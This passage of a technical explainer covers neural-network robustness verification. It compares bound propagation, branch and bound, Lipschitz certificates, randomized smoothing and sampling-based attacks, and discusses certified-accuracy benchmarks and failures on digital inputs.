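This network is small enough to solve exactly. The sum h₁ + h₂ equals the largest of 0, u + v, u − v and 2u. In a ball of radius ε, the maximum of these is 2ε, which 2u reaches. The minimum of D is therefore 1 − 2ε, so the ball holds no failure if ε is below 0.5.

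Interval bound propagation reaches a weaker answer by a method that also works on large networks. It carries a range for every number through the network, layer by layer. As Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe it, a linear layer with weights W multiplies the centres of the ranges by W and their half-widths by the absolute values of W. A ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range separately. With ε = 0.2:

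1. Both u and v lie between −0.2 and 0.2.
2. Both u + v and u − v lie between −0.4 and 0.4.
3. After the ReLUs, h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 0.4.
4. Their sum is at most 0.8, so D is at least 0.2 and the ball is clear.

With ε = 0.3, the same steps put h₁ and h₂ between 0 and 0.6. Their sum could then be as high as 1.2, so the lower bound on D is −0.2. The verifier returns "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.4. The bound is loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 0.6 at the same input. Only u = v = 0.3 gives h₁ = 0.6, and only u = 0.3, v = −0.3 gives h₂ = 0.6. On this network, interval bounds rule out failures for every radius below 0.25 but for no larger radius.

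Linear bound propagation loses less, because it keeps each bound as a formula in the inputs. Between −0.6 and 0.6, ReLU(z) never exceeds the straight line 0.5z + 0.3. Applying this to both units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(u + v) + 0.5(u − v) + 0.6 = u + 0.6.

The v's cancel, so the sum is at most 0.9 and D is at least 0.1. This proves, without further work, that the ball of radius ε = 0.3 contains no failure. At ε = 0.4, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.2 on D, so the method can't determine whether that ball contains a failure. The method works here for radii below 1/3.

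### Splitting the ball or the ReLU cases

When a bound is inconclusive, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases, bounds each one separately, and keeps dividing any case that remains unresolved.

One option is to split the ball, which at ε = 0.3 takes a single cut along v = 0. In the half where v runs from 0 to 0.3, u + v is at most 0.6 and u − v is at most 0.3, so plain intervals give h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.9 and D is at least 0.1. The other half is a mirror image, so the same bound holds there and the ball contains no failure. Larger radii need more cuts. Slices of width w along v give D ≥ 1 − 2ε − w, so at ε = 0.49 the slices must be thinner than 0.02, which takes 50 of them.

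Splitting the ball into ever smaller pieces eventually settles every case except a minimum of D that is exactly zero, which can keep the process going forever. The error of the interval bounds shrinks with the pieces, so if the minimum is positive, the bounds will eventually prove that no piece contains a failure. If the minimum is negative, the failures include a solid region, and testing the centre of each piece will eventually hit it. But halving the range of every pixel in a 28×28 image makes 2^784 pieces, so this kind of splitting suits networks with few inputs.

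The other option is to split on whether each ReLU is on or off. In our example, three cases are enough at ε = 0.3:

- If the first unit is off, D = 1 − h₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If the first is on and the second off, D = 1 − (u + v), which is at least 0.4.
- If both are on, D = 1 − 2u, which is at least 0.4.

This gives the exact minimum, and the same three cases work at any radius, including 0.49. The method is complete for a ReLU network because, once every unit is fixed as on or off, D is the smallest of a few linear functions, and minimising it is a standard linear problem.

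A unit is stable if its weighted sum keeps the same sign throughout the ball. A stable unit has only one case, so only unstable units need splitting. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, note that complete verification takes time exponential in the number of unstable units. A hundred of them give up to 2^100 cases, about 10^30, though good bounds usually settle most branches early. Their verifier groups similar images, analyses each ball separately up to an intermediate layer, then attempts one joint proof for the rest of the network. If that fails, it removes one suspect ball and continues with the others. This cut the average time for a set of images from 13 hours to 5.

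### Why complete verification is NP-complete

No known method can quickly decide, for every ReLU network and every ball, whether the ball holds a failure. The reason is that the problem is NP-complete, a result that Brau and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Katz and colleagues on the verifier Reluplex. A problem is in NP if a "yes" answer always has evidence that a computer can check quickly. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP translates efficiently into it. A fast general method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast methods for every problem in NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

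If the answer to "does the ball contain a failure?" is yes, a list of which units are on at some failure is enough to prove it. The network is linear once those units are fixed, so linear programming can quickly find a failure that matches the list.

We can show that the problem is hard by translating 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a robustness check. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", each with three different variables. Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables satisfies every clause. Ladner and colleagues include a set of networks built from such formulas in the 2026 verification competition, as a test with known answers. The construction below uses the same number of units as theirs.

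Give each variable an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true), and write 1 − p for "not p". Then add up two kinds of penalty:

- For each clause "p or q or r", one unit computes ReLU(1 − p − q − r). If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true.
- For each variable, two units compute ReLU(p) − ReLU(2p − 1), which is the distance from p to the nearer of 0 and 1.

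Suppose the right class scores the total penalty P, and the wrong class scores 0 and wins ties. The ball of l∞ radius 1/2 around the point where every input is 1/2 is the whole cube. P is zero at the corners of the cube that satisfy the formula and positive everywhere else, so the classifier has exactly one isolated failure for each satisfying assignment. A complete verifier that proves this ball holds no failure has therefore proved that the formula has no satisfying assignment. With 100 variables, the cube has about 10^30 corners, and the only failure may be at a single corner.

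The difficulty does not depend on ties. Suppose no assignment satisfies the formula, and let s be the total distance of the inputs from their nearest whole numbers. Rounding the inputs gives an assignment that breaks some clause. That clause's three terms are all 0 after rounding, so before rounding they added up to at most s, and the clause's penalty was at least 1 − s. The second kind of penalty contributes s, so P is at least 1. P therefore either reaches 0 somewhere or stays at 1 or above everywhere. If the wrong class scores 1/2 instead of 0, each isolated failure becomes a small region with positive volume, and deciding whether any exist is just as hard.

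NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so the ball around a typical image need not be hard to check, and many are easy.

### The Lipschitz certificate

A cheaper proof uses a single number for the whole network. Let F(x) be the list of all class scores, with Lipschitz constant L in l2 distance, and let class y win at x with margin M. Then the answer cannot change at any l2 distance below

M / (L√2).

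The proof takes three steps:

1. Moving from x to x′ changes the score of y by some amount a and the score of a rival class by some amount b. These are two entries of F(x′) − F(x), so √(a² + b²) ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂.
2. The lead of y over the rival changes by a − b. Since (a − b)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), the size of that change is at most √2 · √(a² + b²).
3. The lead at x′ is therefore at least M − √2 · L‖x′ − x‖₂, which is positive whenever ‖x′ − x‖₂ < M/(L√2).

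A tie is possible at exactly this distance. Brau and colleagues include this boundary in their theorem, so the theorem holds only if a tie there leaves the original answer unchanged.

In the two-unit network, the first layer stretches every change by a factor of √2, the ReLUs never enlarge a change, and adding the two units' outputs enlarges it by at most another factor of √2. So L is at most √2 × 1 × √2 = 2. The margin at u = v = 0 is 1, so the certified l2 radius is 1/(2√2) ≈ 0.354, while the nearest failure, at u = 0.5 and v = 0, is 0.5 away. The certified radius is smaller because it allows for the two scores changing in opposite directions, whereas here the right class's score is constant. The margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, so dividing the margin of 1 by 2 gives a certified radius of 0.5.

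Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid L for a deep network, but usually a huge one. With twenty layers and a constant of 2 each, L would be about a million. Researchers therefore build networks in which no layer can enlarge a change, so that L is at most 1, and train them to have large margins. A large margin is no evidence of stability unless L is known. Brau and colleagues compare such a network with an ordinary ResNet-56 on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet's margin is 10.2, yet changing the image by about 0.07 is enough to change its answer. The constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which with L = 1 corresponds to a margin of 0.34.

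### One failing point

The earlier tie example has one input x, a right score of |x − a|, a wrong score of 0, and a single failure at a. Put a at 0.5 and check around x = 0.8, which is 0.3 away. (With one input, the l2 and l∞ distances are the same.)

| Method | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.35, which includes the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Proved | Proved | Unknown |
| Intervals, halving the ball repeatedly | Proved | Proved | Unknown, however long it runs |
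| Splitting the ReLU cases | Proved | Proved | Counterexample at 0.5 |
| Lipschitz certificate, radius 0.3/√2 ≈ 0.212 | Proved | Unknown | Unknown |

None of the methods certifies the ball that contains the failure. They differ in how much of the failure-free space they can verify and in whether they can find the failing point. Repeated halving never finishes because the minimum of D is exactly zero. Each round verifies every piece except the one that contains 0.5, and no cut or centre lands on 0.5. Splitting the ReLU cases finds the point by solving for the minimum of x − 0.5 where x is at least 0.5. These results assume exact arithmetic, since rounding could turn a minimum of zero into a small positive or negative number.

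### What verifiers can do now

Thirteen tools entered the 2026 competition. α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bound propagation with branch and bound, won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came a close second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI coding tool. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that computes bounds without splitting, produced 544 proofs.

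The 94% reflects the choice of tasks as much as the ability of verifiers in general. All three leading tools solved all 186 tasks on the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have five inputs and 300 units. On the hardest image benchmark, which has 60 tasks on networks trained to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN solved 38 and SuperSimple produced no proofs. That benchmark is difficult by design, since 18 of its tasks come from cases that α,β-CROWN had failed to settle in 1,000 seconds.

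A verifier can use a sound method and still give wrong answers if its code has bugs. Ladner and colleagues count one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, though the count includes answers that lacked a valid counterexample. One benchmark includes planted failures that standard attacks are unlikely to find, to expose verifiers that wrongly report a neighbourhood as free of failures. The organisers eventually want every "proved" result to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

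### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that the ball around the image contains no failure. The true robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore never lower than certified accuracy, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out.

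At an l∞ radius of 2/255, the best figures on CIFAR-10 come from networks whose training already includes interval bounds. Certified training computes the loss from the worst scores that the interval bounds allow, so the network learns weights for which those bounds are tight. Recent methods mix this loss with the loss under attack. Kaulen and colleagues remark that intervals, despite being so loose, currently work best for this purpose. Ladner and colleagues report the following for networks they describe as state of the art, with α,β-CROWN given up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images:

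| Network | l∞ radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven-layer, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Seven-layer | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Seven-layer, wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At 2/255, the narrower network's true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%, and the wide network's is between 60.28% and 74.61%. The wide network may well be more robust, but the verifier ran out of time before it could establish that.

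The 35.49% is not the record at 8/255, where *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned state of the art. Even so, the gap between proven accuracy and accuracy under attack is wide. The best defended network on RobustBench keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the same l∞ radius. That is a different network, trained without regard to verification, and the figure does not show how much of that accuracy a verifier could prove.

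Networks with L = 1 have the best certified results in l2 distance. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracy yet on CIFAR-10. It also extends the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and gains up to 8 percentage points there over earlier Lipschitz networks at radius 1. These results are not comparable with the l∞ table. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an l2 certificate of 0.24 guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.24/√3072 ≈ 0.0043, or about 1.1/255. Conversely, an l∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only 8/255 ≈ 0.031.

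### How far to trust the comparisons

Kaulen and colleagues criticise papers on certified training for usually reporting each method at a single setting, even though every method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. They tuned four methods with 300 trials each per benchmark and compared the whole range of trade-offs. At a radius of 2/255, one recent method beat its published results by more than a percentage point in both kinds of accuracy. At 8/255, all four performed similarly, and the original interval method was still among the best where ordinary accuracy matters most. They conclude that progress at the larger radius has stalled.

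They also found that it is common to tune the settings on the test images, and they did so in their own main experiments to keep the results comparable with earlier papers. When they tuned on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were always worse. The networks in the table above come from the same training library, so their figures may also overstate their performance somewhat.

The share of images a verifier certifies can also vary widely with the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in their seed. All had about 99.5% accuracy. They ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes on each of 100 test images per network. At an l∞ radius of 0.007, it certified 54.3% of the images on average, with a standard deviation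 of 28.9 percentage points across networks. For networks that detect frost in photographs of the surface of Mars, the standard deviation was at most 11.8 points. Among eleven papers they reviewed that claim improvements in certified robustness, the largest gain was 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

The comparison with those eleven papers is weaker than it looks because Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training, and 0.007 is less than a tenth of 0.1, the smaller of the two usual radii for certified training on MNIST. Their results also change fastest at 0.007. The average share certified falls from 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008, so a seed that moves the boundary slightly changes the count a great deal. Networks with certified training may vary much less at the radius they were trained for. Still, the study shows that one training run is not enough to rank two methods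 a few points apart.

A certificate covers one network with fixed weights, so variation between training seeds does not weaken it. Retraining the network, even on the same data, voids every certificate until a verifier has checked the new weights.

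## Can searching or sampling a neighbourhood find an isolated failure?

Random sampling has no chance of hitting an isolated failure, and a gradient search finds one only if the scores around it slope towards it. Both methods test inputs one at a time, so they can show that a ball contains a failure but not that it contains none. A program that passes every ball in which it finds no failure is therefore complete but not sound.

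### What random samples can show

Isolated failures have measure zero, so samples from any distribution with a density miss them with probability one, however many there are. In the fat Cantor example, sound checks fail at 99% of inputs at every radius, yet random sampling from the same intervals finds no failures. The results differ because a sound check depends on the closure of the failure set, while sampling depends only on the set's measure.

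Finding no failures in a random sample limits how much of the ball is likely to fail. If failures fill a share p of the ball, then N independent samples, drawn uniformly, all miss them with probability (1 − p)^N. For p = 3/N this is about e^−3, or 5%. So if none of the N samples fails, we can say with 95% confidence that failures fill at most about 3/N of the ball, or 0.15% for 2,000 samples.

In high dimensions, a large failure region can fill far less than 0.15% of the ball. A round pocket of failures that lies inside the ball and leaves out its centre has at most half the ball's radius. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, it fills at most 2^−3072 of the ball's volume, or about 10^−925. Sampling can miss even a thick region. If every point beyond a flat boundary halfway between the centre and the surface is a failure, the failing share is still below 10^−190.

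### Random noise against attacks on trained networks

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared the two kinds of search on the same images. They made a two-class problem from each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and trained a small convolutional network on each. The networks labelled 94% of test images correctly on average. For each correctly labelled image, the researchers computed the direction in which the loss rises fastest and looked for the shortest step in that direction, up to an l2 length of 5, that changed the answer. They found one for 70% to 99.8% of the test images, depending on the problem. (The average over the 45 problems is about 90%, although the paper's text gives 79.48%.)

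They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each of these images, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. The averages below are calculated from the paper's results for each problem.

| Length of random perturbation, relative to the attack | Attackable test images that at least one of the 2,000 perturbations fooled | Range over the 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0% to 0.26% |
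| 2 | 0.2% | 0% to 1.47% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 0.10% to 16.57% |
| 10 | 28% | 4.7% to 58.8% |

Perturbations at the largest size are drastic. For one picture of a cat, the attack had length 1.94 and changed no colour value by more than 0.19. Random perturbations of length 19.4 changed some values by more than the full range from black to white, yet only 83 of the 2,000 fooled the network. (That is 4.15%. The paper prints 0.0415%.)

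A flat boundary would explain why noise so rarely crosses it. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation ten times as long as the shortest route to the boundary typically covers about 10/√3072, or 18%, of the distance to it. Fewer than one such perturbation in 50 million would cross. The 28% in the last row is far more than this predicts, probably because the attack tried only one direction per image and so overestimated the distance. If the real boundary were at 60% of the recorded distance, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of 2,000 perturbations would cross it. Curved boundaries may also contribute.

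### The two-ball model

Sutton and colleagues also prove that this pattern arises in a very simple setting. Two classes are spread uniformly over two balls of radius 1 in n dimensions, with their centres 2ε apart, and the classifier divides them by the flat boundary midway between the centres. They prove three bounds:

- a random input is misclassified with probability at most ½(1 − ε²)^(n/2);
- a random input is misclassified or has a failure within δ with probability at least 1 − ½(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2), for δ between ε and 1 + ε;
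- a random perturbation from the ball of radius δ leads to an error with probability at most (1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2), for δ greater than ε.

With n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, the classifier is wrong on at most one input in ten million, and all but at most one in ten million have a failure within distance 0.2. But a random perturbation from the ball of that radius leads to an error at most once in about 45,000 tries. Concentration of measure causes both effects, because it puts a typical input about ε from the boundary and makes a typical random perturbation run almost parallel to the boundary.

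Sampling misses the failures here even though they fill everything on the wrong side of the boundary, because there is a gap of about ε between typical inputs and the boundary. In a variant with two half-balls that touch, random perturbations caused errors at a substantial rate that hardly changed with the dimension.

The theorems also allow uneven distributions, with a density up to Aⁿ times the uniform one, but the bounds then weaken quickly. In the example above, A would have to be below about 1.0035 for all three bounds to improve as n grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are much more concentrated than this. The model therefore illustrates the experiments but does not prove that trained networks must behave this way.

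### Later tests with noise

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a newer and much larger comparison, found the same gap. It evaluated 229 networks on seven datasets under both random noise and attacks. The table gives its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the average probability that a correctly classified image is still classified correctly when every colour value shifts by a random amount up to the stated limit. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks.

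| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Correct under noise up to 0.03 | Correct under noise up to 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With uniform random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | About 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

On about 90% of the images that the ordinarily trained network classified correctly, noise up to 0.03 caused errors at most 1% of the time. AutoAttack still fooled the network on essentially every image. Training with noise made the network more resistant to noise but not to attacks, while adversarial training helped with both. Sutton and colleagues had found much the same about noise on their two-class problems, where training with it lowered accuracy and did little to reduce the share of attackable images.

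Making failures rare can be a very different goal from eliminating them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses linear classifiers in a simple model of the data. In high dimensions, a classifier that must withstand any fixed share of perturbations below 100%, such as 99.9%, can be almost as accurate as one with no such requirement. If it must withstand all of them, the loss of accuracy does not shrink to zero as the dimension grows.

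Guarantees against random changes now exist for language models too. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) bounds how far a model's outputs move when a prompt changes at random, for example through typos or different formatting. The bounds hold with a chosen probability over the random changes, so they do not cover a change that an attacker picks.

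### Why gradients find thick regions

A gradient-based attack can find the direction that random perturbations almost always miss. In the two-ball model, Sutton and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss points along the shortest route to the boundary from every input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same idea on networks with curved boundaries. It takes many small steps, each in a direction that raises the loss, and moves the input back into the neighbourhood whenever a step leaves it. If a thick region of failures lies nearby, the loss usually rises well before the input reaches that region, and small steps can't jump over it.

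Gradients can also lead a search to a single failing point. In the earlier tie example, the only failure is at a = 0.5. The margin, |x − a|, falls steadily as the search approaches 0.5 from either side, so each step heads towards the failure. Whether the search lands on it depends on the step length. Starting from 0.8, steps of 0.1 reach 0.5 exactly, but steps of 0.07 reach 0.52, jump to 0.45, and then alternate between the two. A search that sets its step length by dividing the margin by its slope moves 0.3 and reaches the failure in one step.

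That works because the slope extends all the way to the starting point. Suppose instead that the right class always scores 0.5 and the wrong class scores

0.5 × max(0, 1 − |x − a|/w),

with ties again going to the wrong class. A small ReLU network can compute this, and its only failure is still at a. But the wrong score is exactly 0 at any distance greater than w from a. With w equal to one millionth, a gradient search from 0.8 has no direction to follow and never moves. Starting again from a random point between 0 and 1 has only a two-in-a-million chance of landing where there is a slope, and in a space of thousands of dimensions the chance is negligible. A hard threshold makes things worse, since the scores can be flat right up to the failing point. A sound verifier still refuses to pass any ball that contains a, and splitting the ReLU cases finds the failure exactly.

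Some classifiers have no useful gradient anywhere. The scores from an ensemble of decision trees, for example, stay constant over whole regions and then jump. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) describes how attackers query such models instead. One method estimates slopes from score differences between nearby inputs, another makes random changes within an l∞ ball, and a third uses only the predicted labels. These methods can find thick regions of failures, but they detect a single failing point surrounded by constant scores only if a query happens to hit it.

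### What a failed attack is worth

Salvatore and colleagues note that accuracies under attack, including those on RobustBench, are only upper bounds, because a stronger attack may find failures that the first one missed. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports that many networks that had seemed reliable did significantly worse when researchers introduced AutoAttack.

A common cause of missed failures is gradient masking, which *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) defines as gradients that are not useful for finding adversarial examples. One test for it is to let the attacker change every pixel by any amount. The neighbourhood then contains every possible image, including images from other classes, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studies attacks on networks that read ballots, one gradient attack with this much freedom still left a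 network 16% accurate, so the attack missed failures that certainly existed.

Masking can greatly inflate published results. A defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. Its reported robust accuracy at an l∞ radius of 8/255 was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) showed that the defence's randomness and its method of combining representations severely masked the gradients. Their attacks, adapted to the defence, reduced robust accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100.

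The first version of their evaluation had its own bug, which made the changes ten times larger than the defence allowed. They later corrected it. Anyone can detect such a mistake by measuring how far the altered image is from the original and running the network on it. There is no comparable way to check a claim that an attack found nothing because no altered image within the allowed limit fools the network.

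### Randomized smoothing

Sampling can support a guarantee about a whole ball, but for a different classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g. To classify x, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and ask which class f is most likely to return:

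g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = c).

Let pA be the probability of the most likely class and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that g gives the same answer at every input closer to x, in l2 distance, than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then Φ⁻¹ gives 2.326 and −2.326, and R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

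With two classes, the worst arrangement of the 1% of wrong answers puts them all beyond a flat boundary, which must then be 2.326σ ≈ 1.16 from x. If x moves that far towards the boundary, half of the noisy copies fall on the wrong side and the vote is tied. With any other arrangement, x can move at least as far before the original class loses its majority.

The formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of each class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The difference between two classes' values therefore changes by at most 2/σ per unit of distance, and dividing the margin by 2/σ gives R.

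### The certificate does not cover the original classifier

The theorem assumes nothing about f, so f may have jumps, isolated failures or dense failures. The smoothed classifier g depends only on the probability that f returns each class under Gaussian noise, so changing f on a set of measure zero changes neither g nor R.

Suppose that all inputs have the same true label, and that f is wrong at every input with rational coordinates and right everywhere else. The failures are dense, so no sound check of f passes at any input. But f classifies a noisy copy of any input correctly with probability one, so the smoothed classifier g is right everywhere, including where f fails, and its certified radius is infinite.

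The original classifier f could be wrong at every input in the certified ball, not just on a set of measure zero, and the effect on pA would be far too small to detect. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3072 ≈ 28, while the certified radius in the example is 1.16. The probability that a noisy copy of x falls inside the ball is below 10^−3500. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as replacing the original classifier, and the guarantee holds only for someone who uses the replacement.

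Smoothing also restricts the new classifier's isolated failures. The class probabilities of g are continuous even if f jumps. Where the true label is locally constant, a classifier with continuous scores can have an isolated failure only at an exact tie, and Cohen and colleagues leave g undefined at ties.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network f, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it by sampling. They used 100,000 noisy copies of each image to calculate a lower confidence bound on pA, which left at most a 0.1% chance that any given certificate was wrong. On average, 10,000 certificates could therefore include about ten wrong ones.

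The number of samples also limits the radius. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the 3/N rule, adjusted from 95% to 99.9% confidence, implies that other classes have a total probability of at most about 6.9/100,000. R is therefore at most about 3.8σ, even if f returns the same class everywhere.

On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of test images at an l2 radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The certificates for radius 3 needed more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. Each certificate took 110 seconds. Computation time remains a problem, and both *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) and *RRISE* (2026) try to reduce it by using fewer samples.

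Using g takes fewer samples than certifying it, but the program must still take a vote among copies of every new input, and it may abstain if the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ImageNet images with 100 copies per image, and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can make abstentions much more common by pushing the vote close to a tie, even though the certificate still holds for the exact g, which the program only estimates.

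## What changes when inputs and arithmetic are digital?

The arguments so far have mostly treated inputs as points in a continuous space and networks as computing exactly. On a computer, however, an image file usually stores each pixel value as one of 256 levels, a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the processor rounds the results of most calculations.

### Every digital image is isolated

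There are 256^784 (about 10^1888) grey images of 28×28 pixels and about 10^7398 colour images of CIFAR-10 size. Any two different images differ by at least one brightness step, 1/255, in some value, so a ball of l∞ radius below 1/255 around an image contains no other image.

Every image, including every failure, is therefore an isolated point of the space. A dense set must contain every isolated point, so failures are dense only if the classifier is wrong on every image. The words "isolated" and "dense" thus no longer help to describe a classifier.

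Digital inputs are finite in number, but there are still too many to check one by one. The l∞ ball of radius 8/255 around a CIFAR-10 image allows up to 17 levels for each of 3,072 values, or up to about 10^3780 images. Verifiers therefore still work with the continuous ball. A proof for that ball also covers the digital images in it, but a failed check does not necessarily mean that any digital image fails, because all the failures may lie between digital images.

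The earlier network with seven folding layers fails only where every pixel value is an odd multiple of 1/256. Stored pixel values are k/255 for a whole number k, and none of these is an odd multiple of 1/256. In exact arithmetic, the network is therefore right on every digital image, yet a sound check over the real numbers cannot certify any of them at a radius of 1/256 or more.

A coarser grid can make checking trivial. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, studied defences that round every pixel to one of a few levels before the network reads the image. If the only levels are black and white, split at 0.5, a pixel at 0.1 stays black after any change of up to 0.3. If every pixel is more than 0.3 from the threshold, an attacker limited to changes of 0.3 cannot alter what the network receives. This approach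 works on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white, and Chen and colleagues could certify robustness there. It fails on CIFAR-10 because the colour values don't form well-separated groups. Keeping the network accurate requires many closely spaced levels, so small changes push pixels from one level to another.

### Separation and covering radius

We need a scale to describe how isolated and how widespread digital failures are. Failures are δ-separated if any two are at least δ apart, so a large δ means they are well isolated. The covering radius R is the smallest distance such that every input lies within R of a failure, so a small R means failures are found everywhere.

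In a continuous cube with two or more failures, R is at least δ/2. The point δ/2 along the straight line from one failure to another is at least δ/2 from every failure, because the other failures are all at least δ from the first one. If failures are dense, R is 0, so no positive δ is possible. But if R is small but positive, the failures can still be separated.

The Hamming code, which computers use to correct single-bit errors, gives a striking example. Take black-and-white images of 1,023 pixels, say 31 by 33, and let the distance between two images be the number of pixels in which they differ (the Hamming distance). Number the pixels from 1 to 1,023 and write each number with ten binary digits. For each of the ten digit positions, count the white pixels whose number has a 1 there. Suppose that all images have the same true label, and that the classifier fails exactly when all ten counts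 are even. Then:

- **One image in 1,024 fails.** The pixels numbered 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512 each affect only one count. However we set the other 1,013 pixels, exactly one setting of these ten makes every count even.
- **Any two failures differ in at least three pixels.** Changing one pixel of a failure makes at least one count odd. So does changing two, because their numbers differ in some digit, and only one of them affects that count.
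- **Every image is at most one pixel from a failure.** If some counts are odd, write 1 in those positions and 0 in the others. This spells out the number of a pixel, and changing that pixel makes every count even.

For instance, if only pixels 3 and 5 are white, their binary numbers end in 011 and 101. Writing 1 for each column with an odd number of 1s and 0 for the others gives 110, which is 6, so turning pixel 6 white produces a failure.

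A random test of 500 images finds no failure with probability (1 − 1/1024)^500, or about 61%. Finding a failure with 95% probability would take about 3,070 images sampled at random from the whole space. A sound check of radius 1 fails at every image, because each ball contains exactly one failure. The check also takes little compute here, because each ball contains only 1,024 images.

A ReLU network can have exactly these failures, without any ties. Each count runs from 0 to 512, and nine folds of the kind used earlier determine whether it is odd. Doing this for all ten counts takes 180 units. The right class's score is the number of odd counts, and the wrong class's score is always 0.5. The network therefore fails by a margin of 0.5 when no count is odd, which happens on one image in 1,024, and is right by at least 0.5 on the rest. In continuous space, this margin guarantees a ball of failures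 around each failing image, but the ball contains no other digital image.

### No sound check passes at the covering radius

For any failure set with covering radius R, every closed ball of radius R or more contains a failure, so no sound check passes at those radii. At any smaller radius, at least one ball contains no failures, since otherwise the covering radius would be smaller than R. Whether a given test image passes at such a radius depends on its distance to the nearest failure.

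Failures can be far rarer than in the Hamming example and still make every check fail. Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10-sized images fails only when all 3,072 colour values (0 to 255) are in the list 8, 24, 40, …, 248. Every value is within 8 steps of the list, so R is 8/255 in l∞ distance, and any two failures are at least 16/255 apart. Only one image in 16^3072, or about 10^3699, is a failure. No feasible random test would find one, but at the usual radius of 8/255 no sound check passes anywhere. At 7/255 some checks can pass, for example at the all-black image, whose nearest failure is 8 steps away.

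### Text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a prompt has 100 tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, swapping one token gives 100 × 99,999 other prompts, or about 10 million. Swapping two gives 4,950 × 99,999², or about 49.5 trillion. At 1,000 prompts a second, a program could test every one-token swap in under three hours, but testing every two-token swap would take nearly 1,600 years.

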